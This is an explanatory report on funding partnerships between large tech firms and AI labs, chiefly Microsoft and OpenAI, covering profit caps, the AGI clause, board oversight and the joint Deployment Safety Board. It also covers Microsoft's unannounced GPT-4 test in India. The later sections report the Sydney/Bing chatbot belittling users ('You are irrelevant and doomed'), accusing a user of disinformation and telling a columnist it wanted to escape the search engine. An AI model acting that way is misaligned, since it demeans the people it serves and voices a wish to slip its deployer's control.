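# Partnerships between large technology firms and AI labs, and who oversees the tests partners run

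## Who the partners are and what a board can approve

Since 2019, large technology firms have paid for much of the work of AI labs, the companies that train advanced AI models. Microsoft has funded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google have funded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Such a firm, called the lab's partner, supplies money and computing power. In return, it usually gets part ownership of the lab and a share of some sales, and it may put the lab's models into its own products.

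A partner that can run a lab's models can also test an unfinished one on the public. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge and without clearance from the safety board the two companies had set up together, Madhyamam Online reported, citing an investigation in The New Yorker. One of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee on the way out of a board meeting, according to a passage of the same investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. The directors could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but they could hardly object to the test before they knew about it.

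How far a lab's board can oversee a test like this depends partly on what the partner has bought and partly on what people mean when they tell the directors that something has been approved.

### Why labs need partners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the advanced models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the figure to move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One partner told the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the quality of a model now depends mostly on how much computing power goes into training it. The FTC cites Amodei's figures in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the fullest public account of how the partnerships work. Its staff used a legal power to demand internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. They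 made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. They also blacked out many of the details before publication, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of terms exist than of which company agreed to which.

The sums have since grown. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing opened its accounts to outsiders. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025. A year later these costs had fallen to 55 per cent of revenue, but only because revenue had climbed to $16.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. At least $121.3 billion of its commitments go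 to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, identifies this mismatch as the main danger to its margins. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which might in time reduce its dependence on the three firms.

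A partner is both a shareholder in a lab and its supplier. It often sells the lab's products too, and it is usually a rival, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI products. FTC staff found that the agreements required labs to spend a large part of the partner's investment on the partner's own cloud services, which are computing power rented over the internet. Much of the money therefore tends to return to the partner, which makes the investment safer than it looks. One partner wrote that if its lab ran out of money, it could resell the machines or use them itself.

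### What the partner gets

Equity is a share in the ownership of the lab, and it gains value when the lab does. Ordinary shares carry votes, but labs have found ways to sell ownership without control. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a class of shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares match the public's except in voting and conversion, and their holders can vote only when the law requires it.

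A revenue share is a fixed portion of its sales that one company pays to another. The split can be lopsided. When a customer spends a dollar on model use through a cloud partner, OpenAI records about 20 cents as revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic records the whole dollar, so the two labs' sales figures are hard to compare.

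The most important contract term for oversight is probably the intellectual property (IP) licence, which gives the partner the right to use the lab's models, code or research. FTC staff found that partners had significant access to all of these, and that some agreements may let each company place engineers inside the other. Once a partner has a working copy of a model on its own servers, it can run a test without the lab's help.

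Exclusivity means that the lab deals with only one partner, for instance by renting all its computing power from that partner. Parity, a milder version, requires that the partner receive the same models as everyone else, at the same time and with the same features. At least one agreement in the FTC study effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. Under such a term, the partner has each new model by release day at the latest, and in practice surely some time before.

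Some partners also get a seat on the lab's board or send a non-voting observer. A person with a board seat is a director, who can vote and owes duties to the lab. One person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. An observer attends meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft took an observer role at OpenAI a few weeks after the directors fired Altman in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024). It gave up the role in July 2024, while under scrutiny from competition authorities, and OpenAI promised regular meetings with its partners and investors instead, according to ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat*. Other contracts give the partner advance notice of important decisions or a right to advise on them.

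Observer roles and notice rights of this kind let the partner learn about the lab, but they don't let the lab's directors learn what the partner is doing with a model. A lab that wants to know has to add a separate contract term requiring the partner to report it, or rely on its staff hearing of it.

### What directors do

A company's directors choose the chief executive, approve budgets and large corporate changes, and oversee the managers who run the company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the role of a nonprofit board to a jury in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers were paying him, but this part of his testimony was standard. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that the board oversees the officers and employees, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important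 jobs, and that it may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

The weak point of board oversight is that directors meet a few times a year and get most of what they know about the company from the managers they are supposed to be judging. Schizer told the jury that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. That standard is surely right, but a board can enforce it only after finding out that something was missing. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified in the same trial that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them.

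Employees can fill some of the gap. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else". They had an obvious stake in saying so, but the point holds for any large organisation, so a board's knowledge depends on whether staff feel free to approach it.

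News of a test has to pass through more people to reach the lab's directors when a partner runs it. The partner's engineers know first, then perhaps their managers, then whoever handles the relationship at the lab, then the lab's executives, and only then the directors. Any of these people can fail to pass the news on without lying. The directors' strongest power is dismissal, but they can use it only on the lab's own chief executive, not on anyone at the partner.

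What directors must do with the information depends on the kind of organisation they serve. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and they treat money as a means to that mission. Directors of an ordinary company also owe care and loyalty, but they serve the company and its shareholders, so product safety matters to them chiefly because an unsafe product will eventually cost the company money. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Anthropic says its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

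Suppose a partner wants to test an unfinished model on the public because a competitor is about to launch. A nonprofit director has to ask whether the test serves the mission, while a director of an ordinary company has to ask whether the early start is worth the risk to the business. Directors of a public benefit corporation might be able to defend either approving or refusing the test, because the duty to "balance" interests gives them a lot of discretion. OpenAI's board was a nonprofit board in 2022, with the strictest of these duties. It still is, but most of its members now also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit business, a public benefit corporation, where they owe a different duty. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site run by critics of the company, puts the number at nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors.

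### Four things that "approved" can mean

Several of the disputes about OpenAI center on who had approved what. People at labs and partners use "approved" loosely, and it can mean at least four different things.

The contract may give the partner the right to run the test (contract permission). Negotiators settle this once, possibly years before the model in question exists. Directors who vote for the agreement are voting on a whole deal, with billions of dollars of investment and computing power, and have not looked at any particular model. A contract can also attach conditions to the right. If it requires a safety review first, for example, the partner has no right to run the test until somebody has done the review.

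Joint clearance means that a body with members from both companies has examined a model and approved it. The main example is the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review advanced models before either company makes them available to users. It is not a board of directors. Its clearance covers only what it reviewed, a limit that a summary can easily obscure. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this episode from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

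The approval may be management sign-off, meaning that the lab's executives decided to go ahead. According to the Sun Journal, before OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in 2024, company leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the safety tests found anything alarming. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of risks and advised the leaders, who made the decision. Sign-off can also rest on hearsay. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Even if the lawyers had said this, their opinion would have covered only whether the rules required a review, not whether the model was safe.

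Finally, the directors may have heard about the specific test and agreed to it. Board consent in this sense requires both, and managers have a motive to present hearing about a plan as agreeing to it. In an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company's safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan for a chip venture, and Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. The exchange concerned employees, but a board that has only been told about a plan can also be wrongly described as having approved it.

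No board could vote on every product experiment, and trying would waste directors' time. It is more workable for directors to adopt a rule about which tests must come to them or one of their committees, and leave the rest to management. This still depends on someone below the board noticing that a test falls under the rule.

Any of the four can be present without the others. A partner might hold a valid licence for a test that no reviewer has seen. Executives might sign off on a release that the joint body has cleared, and never mention it to the board. So when a manager tells the directors that a model "has approval", they can usefully ask who gave the approval and which version it covers.

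### Limited tests and full releases

In a full release, the lab or its partner announces the model and opens it to the public or to all its customers. Journalists and researchers start trying to break it within hours. A limited test exposes an unreleased model to only some real users, such as those in one country or a small fraction of a website's visitors. Both are deployment because people outside the company are using the model.

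Limited tests are useful because real users do things that no internal tester thinks of, and if the model misbehaves in front of a few thousand people, the company can switch it off before it reaches millions. Software firms run such tests all the time, which is partly why they can escape review. A team that regards a test as routine product work may not think to ask the safety reviewers, particularly if the procedure covers "launches" and the test isn't one. If the partner runs the test under its own brand and on its own machines, the lab's staff may see little sign of it either. Unannounced tests also don't attract outside attention. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, by Al-Sibai, reports that evidence of Microsoft's late 2022 trial of its Bing chatbot in India reached a wider public only after the Western launch had gone wrong, when the cognitive scientist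 Gary Marcus drew attention to it.

A small test of a modest model may still merit a board's attention because it builds the habit of following safety processes. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in 2026 that GPT-4 itself had not been a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, her concern was that the company needed processes it could rely on people to follow by the time the models became more powerful. That argument looks stronger now than it would have in 2022. Having few users limits some harms, such as bad advice, quite well, but it does much less against a model that can act on other computers, where one session might be enough to cause harm.

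A limited release can still receive close review. In June 2026, as OpenAI prepared a preview of its model GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). Those first customers faced more scrutiny than the general public does at an ordinary launch because the checks applied to the preview itself.

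## 2019 to 2023: What Microsoft's money bought at OpenAI

Microsoft obtained its rights to OpenAI's models through three agreements, signed in July 2019, March 2021 and January 2023. The companies announced the first $1 billion, the exclusive cloud arrangement and that Microsoft would license some of OpenAI's technology, but they did not release the detailed terms, as GeekWire noted in 2019. Outsiders learned most of the rest from exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit, including the limits on Microsoft's returns, its veto over changes to OpenAI's structure and the text of the 2019 contract. Only press reports describe how the companies agreed to split profits in 2023. GeekWire later reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and wrote the fullest account of the relationship, though many of those documents were exhibits that Musk's side had selected to support his claims.

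### A company with a ceiling on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Musk, a co-founder, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2025), in its answer to his lawsuit, says he paid nowhere near that much. The lab needed much of its money for computing. According to the emails GeekWire found, Altman negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft in 2016, spread over three years, and OpenAI moved its research over from Amazon's cloud. A year later it wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, so OpenAI took the project to Google. The lab could still make cloud companies compete for its business. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning the chips that train AI models.

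In early 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit, whose directors controlled it. The nonprofit moved nearly all its intellectual property and employees into the company, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a summary of the court filings. Investors joined as limited partners, who put in money but did not run the business, and each could earn only up to a fixed sum, the cap. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so OpenAI could offer investors a large return and still reserve the largest profits for its mission.

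Microsoft's return on its 2019 investment in OpenAI was capped at 20 times the amount invested. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud services than from its capped return.

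### The agreements of 2019 and 2021

In the first agreement, Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Some commentators suspected that much of the investment would be cloud credits, which OpenAI could spend only with Microsoft. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, replied that it was cash, but Altman said that most of the money would go on computing power, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). OpenAI announced in the same month that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider, so the difference between cash and credits was probably small in practice.

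In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI. But Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion, and they warned in an appendix to their memo that gaps in talent and experience would make an in-house programme slow and risky, as GeekWire reported from the trial. Scott also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of data centres to build. Nadella told the jury that the funding was commercial from the beginning, not charity, according to Quartz (2026).

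The agreement also gave Microsoft a veto over "Major Decisions", which, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that its share of the capital had at one point reached 98 per cent and that it had never rejected a request. This is some evidence of restraint, though OpenAI's managers may also have avoided making requests they expected Microsoft to refuse.

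Within six months of the first agreement, the two companies had built a supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the language model it introduced in 2020. Microsoft then took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and Nadella told colleagues that they should consider Musk's view.

OpenAI was eager to negotiate the next round. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In March the companies closed a second deal, for up to $2 billion, which they did not disclose until January 2023. So when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022, the public did not know that the company had roughly tripled its commitment to OpenAI.

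### The 2023 agreement, with a worked example

Mira Murati, who then led OpenAI's partnerships, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see this figure before they invested again. The two companies were negotiating that summer, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT. On 23 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft announced a further $10 billion (Bass, 2023, *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI as Microsoft officially throws down*). By then, OpenAI had created a new operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. According to Ithildin, its only members were Microsoft and a holding company through which OpenAI's employees and other individuals held their interests.

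The court filings that Ithildin summarises give a separate cap for each investment.

| Agreement | Microsoft's investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | Multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from 2025 | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion before any increase | about 7 |

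*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes the order in which people would get paid, based on documents the journalist saw at the time. OpenAI's first investors would recover their capital, and then Microsoft would receive 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. After that, Microsoft would receive 49 per cent until it reached $92 billion, and other investors and employees would also receive 49 per cent, up to about $150 billion. Once all of them had reached their caps, their shares would revert to the nonprofit. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board contained the same total of $92 billion, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes as the company's target. Later court filings confirmed the $92 billion and show a cap of $150 billion for the employees' vehicle, so Kahn's documents were probably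 genuine, but the percentages still rest on his report alone.

Suppose that OpenAI eventually distributed $200 billion in profits, and leave aside the first investors and the annual increase. Microsoft would recover its $13 billion from the first $17.3 billion of profit, since 75 per cent of $17.3 billion is $13 billion. It would then need another $79 billion to reach its cap. At 49 per cent, this would take a further $161.2 billion of profit. Microsoft would therefore reach $92 billion when total profits had reached about $178.6 billion, and 49 per cent of the remaining $21.4 billion, or $10.5 billion, would go to the nonprofit instead. Without a cap, Microsoft would have received about $102.5 billion. In this example the cap moves roughly a tenth of Microsoft's return to the nonprofit, and only after profits on a scale that few companies have ever made. (Kahn calls the $92 billion a profit,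 which could mean that it came on top of the $13 billion. The caps in the court filings are multiples of the money invested and look like totals.)

The annual increase in the cap could have delayed the nonprofit's turn much further. At 20 per cent, the $60 billion cap would have risen by $12 billion in the first year alone. In early 2023 OpenAI was forecasting just over $1 billion in revenue, before expenses, for 2024. After four increases, the cap on the 2023 investment would have stood at about $124 billion. Nadella accepted the figures in the memo when Musk's lawyer put them to him, but said the return could just as easily have been zero. That was a fair point, since Kahn's documents projected less than $30 million of revenue for 2022 and $544.5 million of expenses.

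Besides its claim on profits, Microsoft had a share of OpenAI's revenue, which it could collect even while OpenAI was losing money. The two companies paid each other until an amendment in April 2026 ended Microsoft's payments. OpenAI announced that its own payments would continue "at the same percentage" but did not give the figure (quoted in Willison, 2026). Wetter put Microsoft's direct revenue from the whole partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025.

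### The AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, so the company excluded it from its deal with Microsoft. The 36-page contract of 2019 defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's board could declare that the lab had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then lose access to future models.

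The nonprofit board's formal power over Microsoft seems to have narrowed in 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies agreed that year on a financial test for AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* summarises the test as a model generating at least $100 billion in profit, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as a system generating the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion or more. Either version would have left the directors less room for judgement. The sum is also close to Microsoft's total cap, so Microsoft might have lost its access only around the time it had collected its full return.

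The clause was a poor way to oversee tests. It let the directors end Microsoft's access to AGI, but gave them no say over an ordinary unfinished model that might insult users or give dangerous advice. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* makes a related objection, that AI could cause a catastrophe well before it met the definition of AGI. The companies handed the decision about AGI to an independent panel in October 2025 and dropped the clause in April 2026.

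### Whether the nonprofit got enough

The companies defend these agreements by saying that they paid for the mission. OpenAI could not have raised such sums through donations, and Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed a young lab when nobody else was willing to. According to GeekWire, he told the jury that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". OpenAI's leaders had made a similar case in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that access to Microsoft's data centres had been critical, and that the partnership created an expectation of useful products but had not changed the core of the lab's culture. Brockman argued that OpenAI could stay less commercial because Microsoft's thousands of salespeople meant it did not have to hire its own. Some former employees disagreed, telling Kahn that the pressure to concentrate on language models had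 grown after Microsoft's first investment because those models had immediate commercial uses.

According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value to others in the 2023 deal without adequately evaluating what it received in return, and he questioned whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit. He had never been an expert witness before. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000. His opinions depend on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

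Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, pressed Schizer on his lack of knowledge about AI technology and his inability to value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to know what a nonprofit board has to do. Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the business was by then worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had fulfilled its responsibility. Experts called by the defence disputed that OpenAI had sacrificed its mission for profit, according to Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026).

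Jackson's figure shows that the nonprofit ended up rich, but it isn't evidence that the directors assessed the deal carefully in January 2023, which Schizer had said they failed to do. The timing partly supports his criticism, because talks began before ChatGPT existed and the companies signed after it had become a sensation. A careful board would at least have asked whether the lab was now worth more. But OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, and it is hard to say who else would have supplied both $10 billion and the computers. Schizer's claim that the board failed to examine the price seems plausible to the extent that the assumed facts are true, but the reports of his testimony include no estimate of what a better deal would have looked like.

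On cross-examination, Nadella conceded that he knew of nobody who had worked full-time for the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research from it, GeekWire reported. This may matter more for oversight than the price, because if the nonprofit had no staff, its directors had nobody of their own to read a licence closely or to find out what Microsoft was doing with a model.

### Whose consent Microsoft needed

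Throughout these years, OpenAI's board formally controlled the for-profit company, and OpenAI's charter gave the board the final say over the lab's intellectual property. Microsoft had no seat on the board and, in Wetter's words, "zero voting rights". Altman seems to have found this arrangement awkward. In February 2022 he shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", according to Ithildin. The stated reason was the legal risk that a charity might end up serving private interests.

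In practice the board had little power to oppose Microsoft. About three quarters of OpenAI's projected spending in 2022 went on computing and data, and the exclusivity terms prevented it from switching cloud companies, as it had when it left Amazon in 2016 and took the Dota 2 project to Google in 2017. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in January 2026, "Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider." Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, since it had diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams. Nadella called this "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and said it was why he wanted access to the intellectual property. But if the two companies fell out, Microsoft would still have its licence and data centres, while OpenAI would need somewhere else to run its models.

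By January 2023 Microsoft was also selling access to OpenAI's models on its cloud and had built them into GitHub's coding assistant, an image generator in Bing and several other programs. Outsiders did not know exactly which models Microsoft received or how early. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* expresses doubt that Microsoft had full access in real time, because its Bing chatbot did not run on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A commenter guessed that Microsoft had taken the raw model and done its own training. If that is right, Microsoft could release a model whose behaviour neither OpenAI's staff nor its directors had shaped.

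Neither the court papers, as GeekWire describes them, nor press accounts of the 2023 deal include a term that made a Microsoft deployment depend on the consent of OpenAI's directors. Such a term may still have existed, because reporters were mostly interested in money and AGI. It would most likely have been in the joint development and collaboration agreements, the contracts on cloud services, licensing and supercomputers that accompanied each investment. Early coverage of the 2019 contract singled out only its definition of AGI. Until somebody points to a clause, it is safer to assume that the directors had no right to approve or refuse a particular product.

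OpenAI's directors controlled the lab's intellectual property, but the lab had already licensed it to Microsoft. Their best chance to attach conditions was when the lab signed each agreement, which was also when it most needed the money. Microsoft, by contrast, had a written right to approve or block major changes at OpenAI. The closest OpenAI had to a similar check on Microsoft's products was the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly.

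## 2021 to 2023: The joint safety board and the GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the review process of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021, the year of their second investment agreement, though no law required it. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a paper for the UK government, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety and had asked companies for their policies. The description is only a few paragraphs long, but it gives a fair idea of what should have happened before Microsoft gave users in India access to GPT-4.

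### How a review works

The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the DSB should review a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably means building the model into another product, as Microsoft did with Bing. Microsoft mentioned no exception for small numbers of users, so on a plain reading the rule covered a test in a single country, though Microsoft did not mention limited tests.

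Before a review, teams at the two companies record how they looked for risks in the model, measured them and tried to reduce them. Microsoft calls these records "detailed artefacts". The teams work from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI, and from OpenAI's experience with earlier models. Where they consider it appropriate, they include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. The review also covers "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do, which developers often don't know when training ends.

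The DSB has many records to read, but the companies that want to release the model write them. The board's members can presumably ask for more information about a model submitted to them, but Microsoft did not describe any way for them to discover that a model had reached users without being submitted.

After the joint review, Microsoft carries out a second one on its own. It examines the model inside a product, where it can add safeguards and check whether they work. For Bing's chatbot, the safeguards included software that blocked harmful answers, hidden instructions to the model, and links to the websites an answer drew on. Having both reviews makes sense because a model that seems harmless in one product can cause trouble in another. The order matters because if Bing's engineers deployed a model that the DSB had not examined, any review Microsoft did by itself was the only check on the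 test, and OpenAI had no part in it.

Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions. Its chairs are Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, the technology chief who had asked Microsoft's board for the first $1 billion for OpenAI. Executives often oversee the risks of projects they have championed, and Scott may have been strict about this one. But unlike the council, the DSB could provide a review by people who did not work for the company launching the product.

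### What the companies left out

Microsoft's description of the DSB does not name the members or explain how they reach a decision, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could block a Microsoft launch. If, for example, each company had three members and a launch needed a unanimous vote, OpenAI could stop any Microsoft product that used its models. If a tie allowed the launching company to go ahead, OpenAI could not stop one alone. If the board only gave advice, the vote would hardly matter. The phrase "joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board" would fit any of these arrangements.

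Microsoft mentioned no penalty for skipping a review either. Without a serious penalty, such as losing access to the next model, a product team has much less reason to wait for a review, especially when a competitor is about to launch. Microsoft also didn't explain whether the review was a condition of its licence to OpenAI's models or just a procedure the companies had agreed to follow. If it was a licence condition, deploying an unreviewed model would be a breach of contract, and OpenAI might have had a legal remedy.

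The most important gap for board oversight is that Microsoft described no duty to tell either company's directors about a review, whether skipped or completed. The DSB's members were well placed to notice when the process had failed, because they knew which models they had seen. If they had no duty to report, OpenAI's directors still depended on the chief executive, or a staff member who decided to speak up, to tell them. In the same paper, Microsoft supported licensing for advanced models and wanted clear "information flows between licensees and their regulators", so that regulators could act quickly. It proposed nothing similar between the DSB and the two boards of directors.

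The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* describes the details of the DSB as "opaque", even though it links to Microsoft's paper, an OpenAI page on frontier risk and an interview with Scott in The Verge. In October 2023, Microsoft still described OpenAI's own policy on developing risky models as "in-progress", so the joint review was probably the most formal safety check that a new OpenAI model had to pass in 2022.

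### Sydney before GPT-4

Microsoft was testing a chatbot on people in India before the DSB existed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor, a news site, that the company had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models", code-named Sydney, there in late 2020. The spokesperson did not identify the earlier models or say whether OpenAI had made them. Microsoft told Al-Sibai only that testing had begun "more than a year ago". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year". The dates are compatible if the trial started in India and spread later. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, who thought that Microsoft had used Sydney in Indonesia too.

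When GPT-4 became available, Microsoft already had a named chatbot with users in India. Its engineers may have seen the new model as another upgrade to a two-year-old trial. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model covered by the companies' own rule could reach the public without anyone considering it a release.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about six months refining it with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind rated highly. It released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft seems to have received a much earlier version. A commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* guessed that Microsoft had done its own training, and linked a passage in Microsoft's account of building the new Bing to August 2022. The commenter also noted that Bing tended to repeat itself, which is more typical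 of a model that has not been refined with human feedback.

An outsider inferred this from blog posts and the chatbot's behavior, so it could be wrong. But if it is right, people were soon using the name GPT-4 for two quite different models, one refined by OpenAI and the other by Microsoft. A safety review of the first would have revealed little about how the second behaved toward users.

### The complaints of November 2022

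On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that reporting it was useless because nobody would listen, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." It called the idea of sharing screenshots "a futile and desperate attempt". Another user thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what Sydney was and asked whether the problem involved Bing.

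Al-Sibai reported an exchange dated 5 December in which a user told the chatbot that Elon Musk owned Twitter, which Musk had bought in October. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still the chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Neither Al-Sibai nor Mollman could confirm that the transcripts were genuine. But they closely resemble conversations that journalists published in February 2023, which Gupta could hardly have copied because he shared his transcripts three months earlier.

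It is less clear that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The date fits, and the Bing chatbot of February 2023, which ran on GPT-4, became hostile to users in the same way. But Microsoft described Sydney as a feature based on "earlier models", and the company may have been running more than one model in India at the time. Agrawal became Twitter's chief executive only in November 2021, so the chatbot had some fairly recent information, but that could have come from search results. The complaints prove that people in India were using a hostile Microsoft chatbot in late 2022, but not which model it ran on.

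The complaints also leave it unclear what Microsoft knew. Gary Marcus, who publicised the thread, took it as a sign that the company had known how badly the chatbot could behave and had "powered through". Parakhin wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The forum representative's bafflement makes Parakhin's account more believable than Marcus's. Semafor said executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but argued that they should have expected trouble anyway. In 2016 Microsoft had released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began posting racial slurs within hours, and had taken it offline in less than a day.

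### OpenAI's warning and the February launch

Microsoft launched the new Bing in early February 2023, although OpenAI had advised it to move more slowly. Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building an early version of GPT-4 into Bing because it could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Within days of the launch, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

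Microsoft had reasons to hurry. According to Roach, its employees worried that ChatGPT was overshadowing their own chatbot, and some resented their limited access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft and OpenAI were also competing to sell the same technology, sometimes to the same customers. OpenAI was in a poor position to insist. If it gave its warning in the weeks before the launch, it was completing a $10 billion deal with Microsoft at the time.

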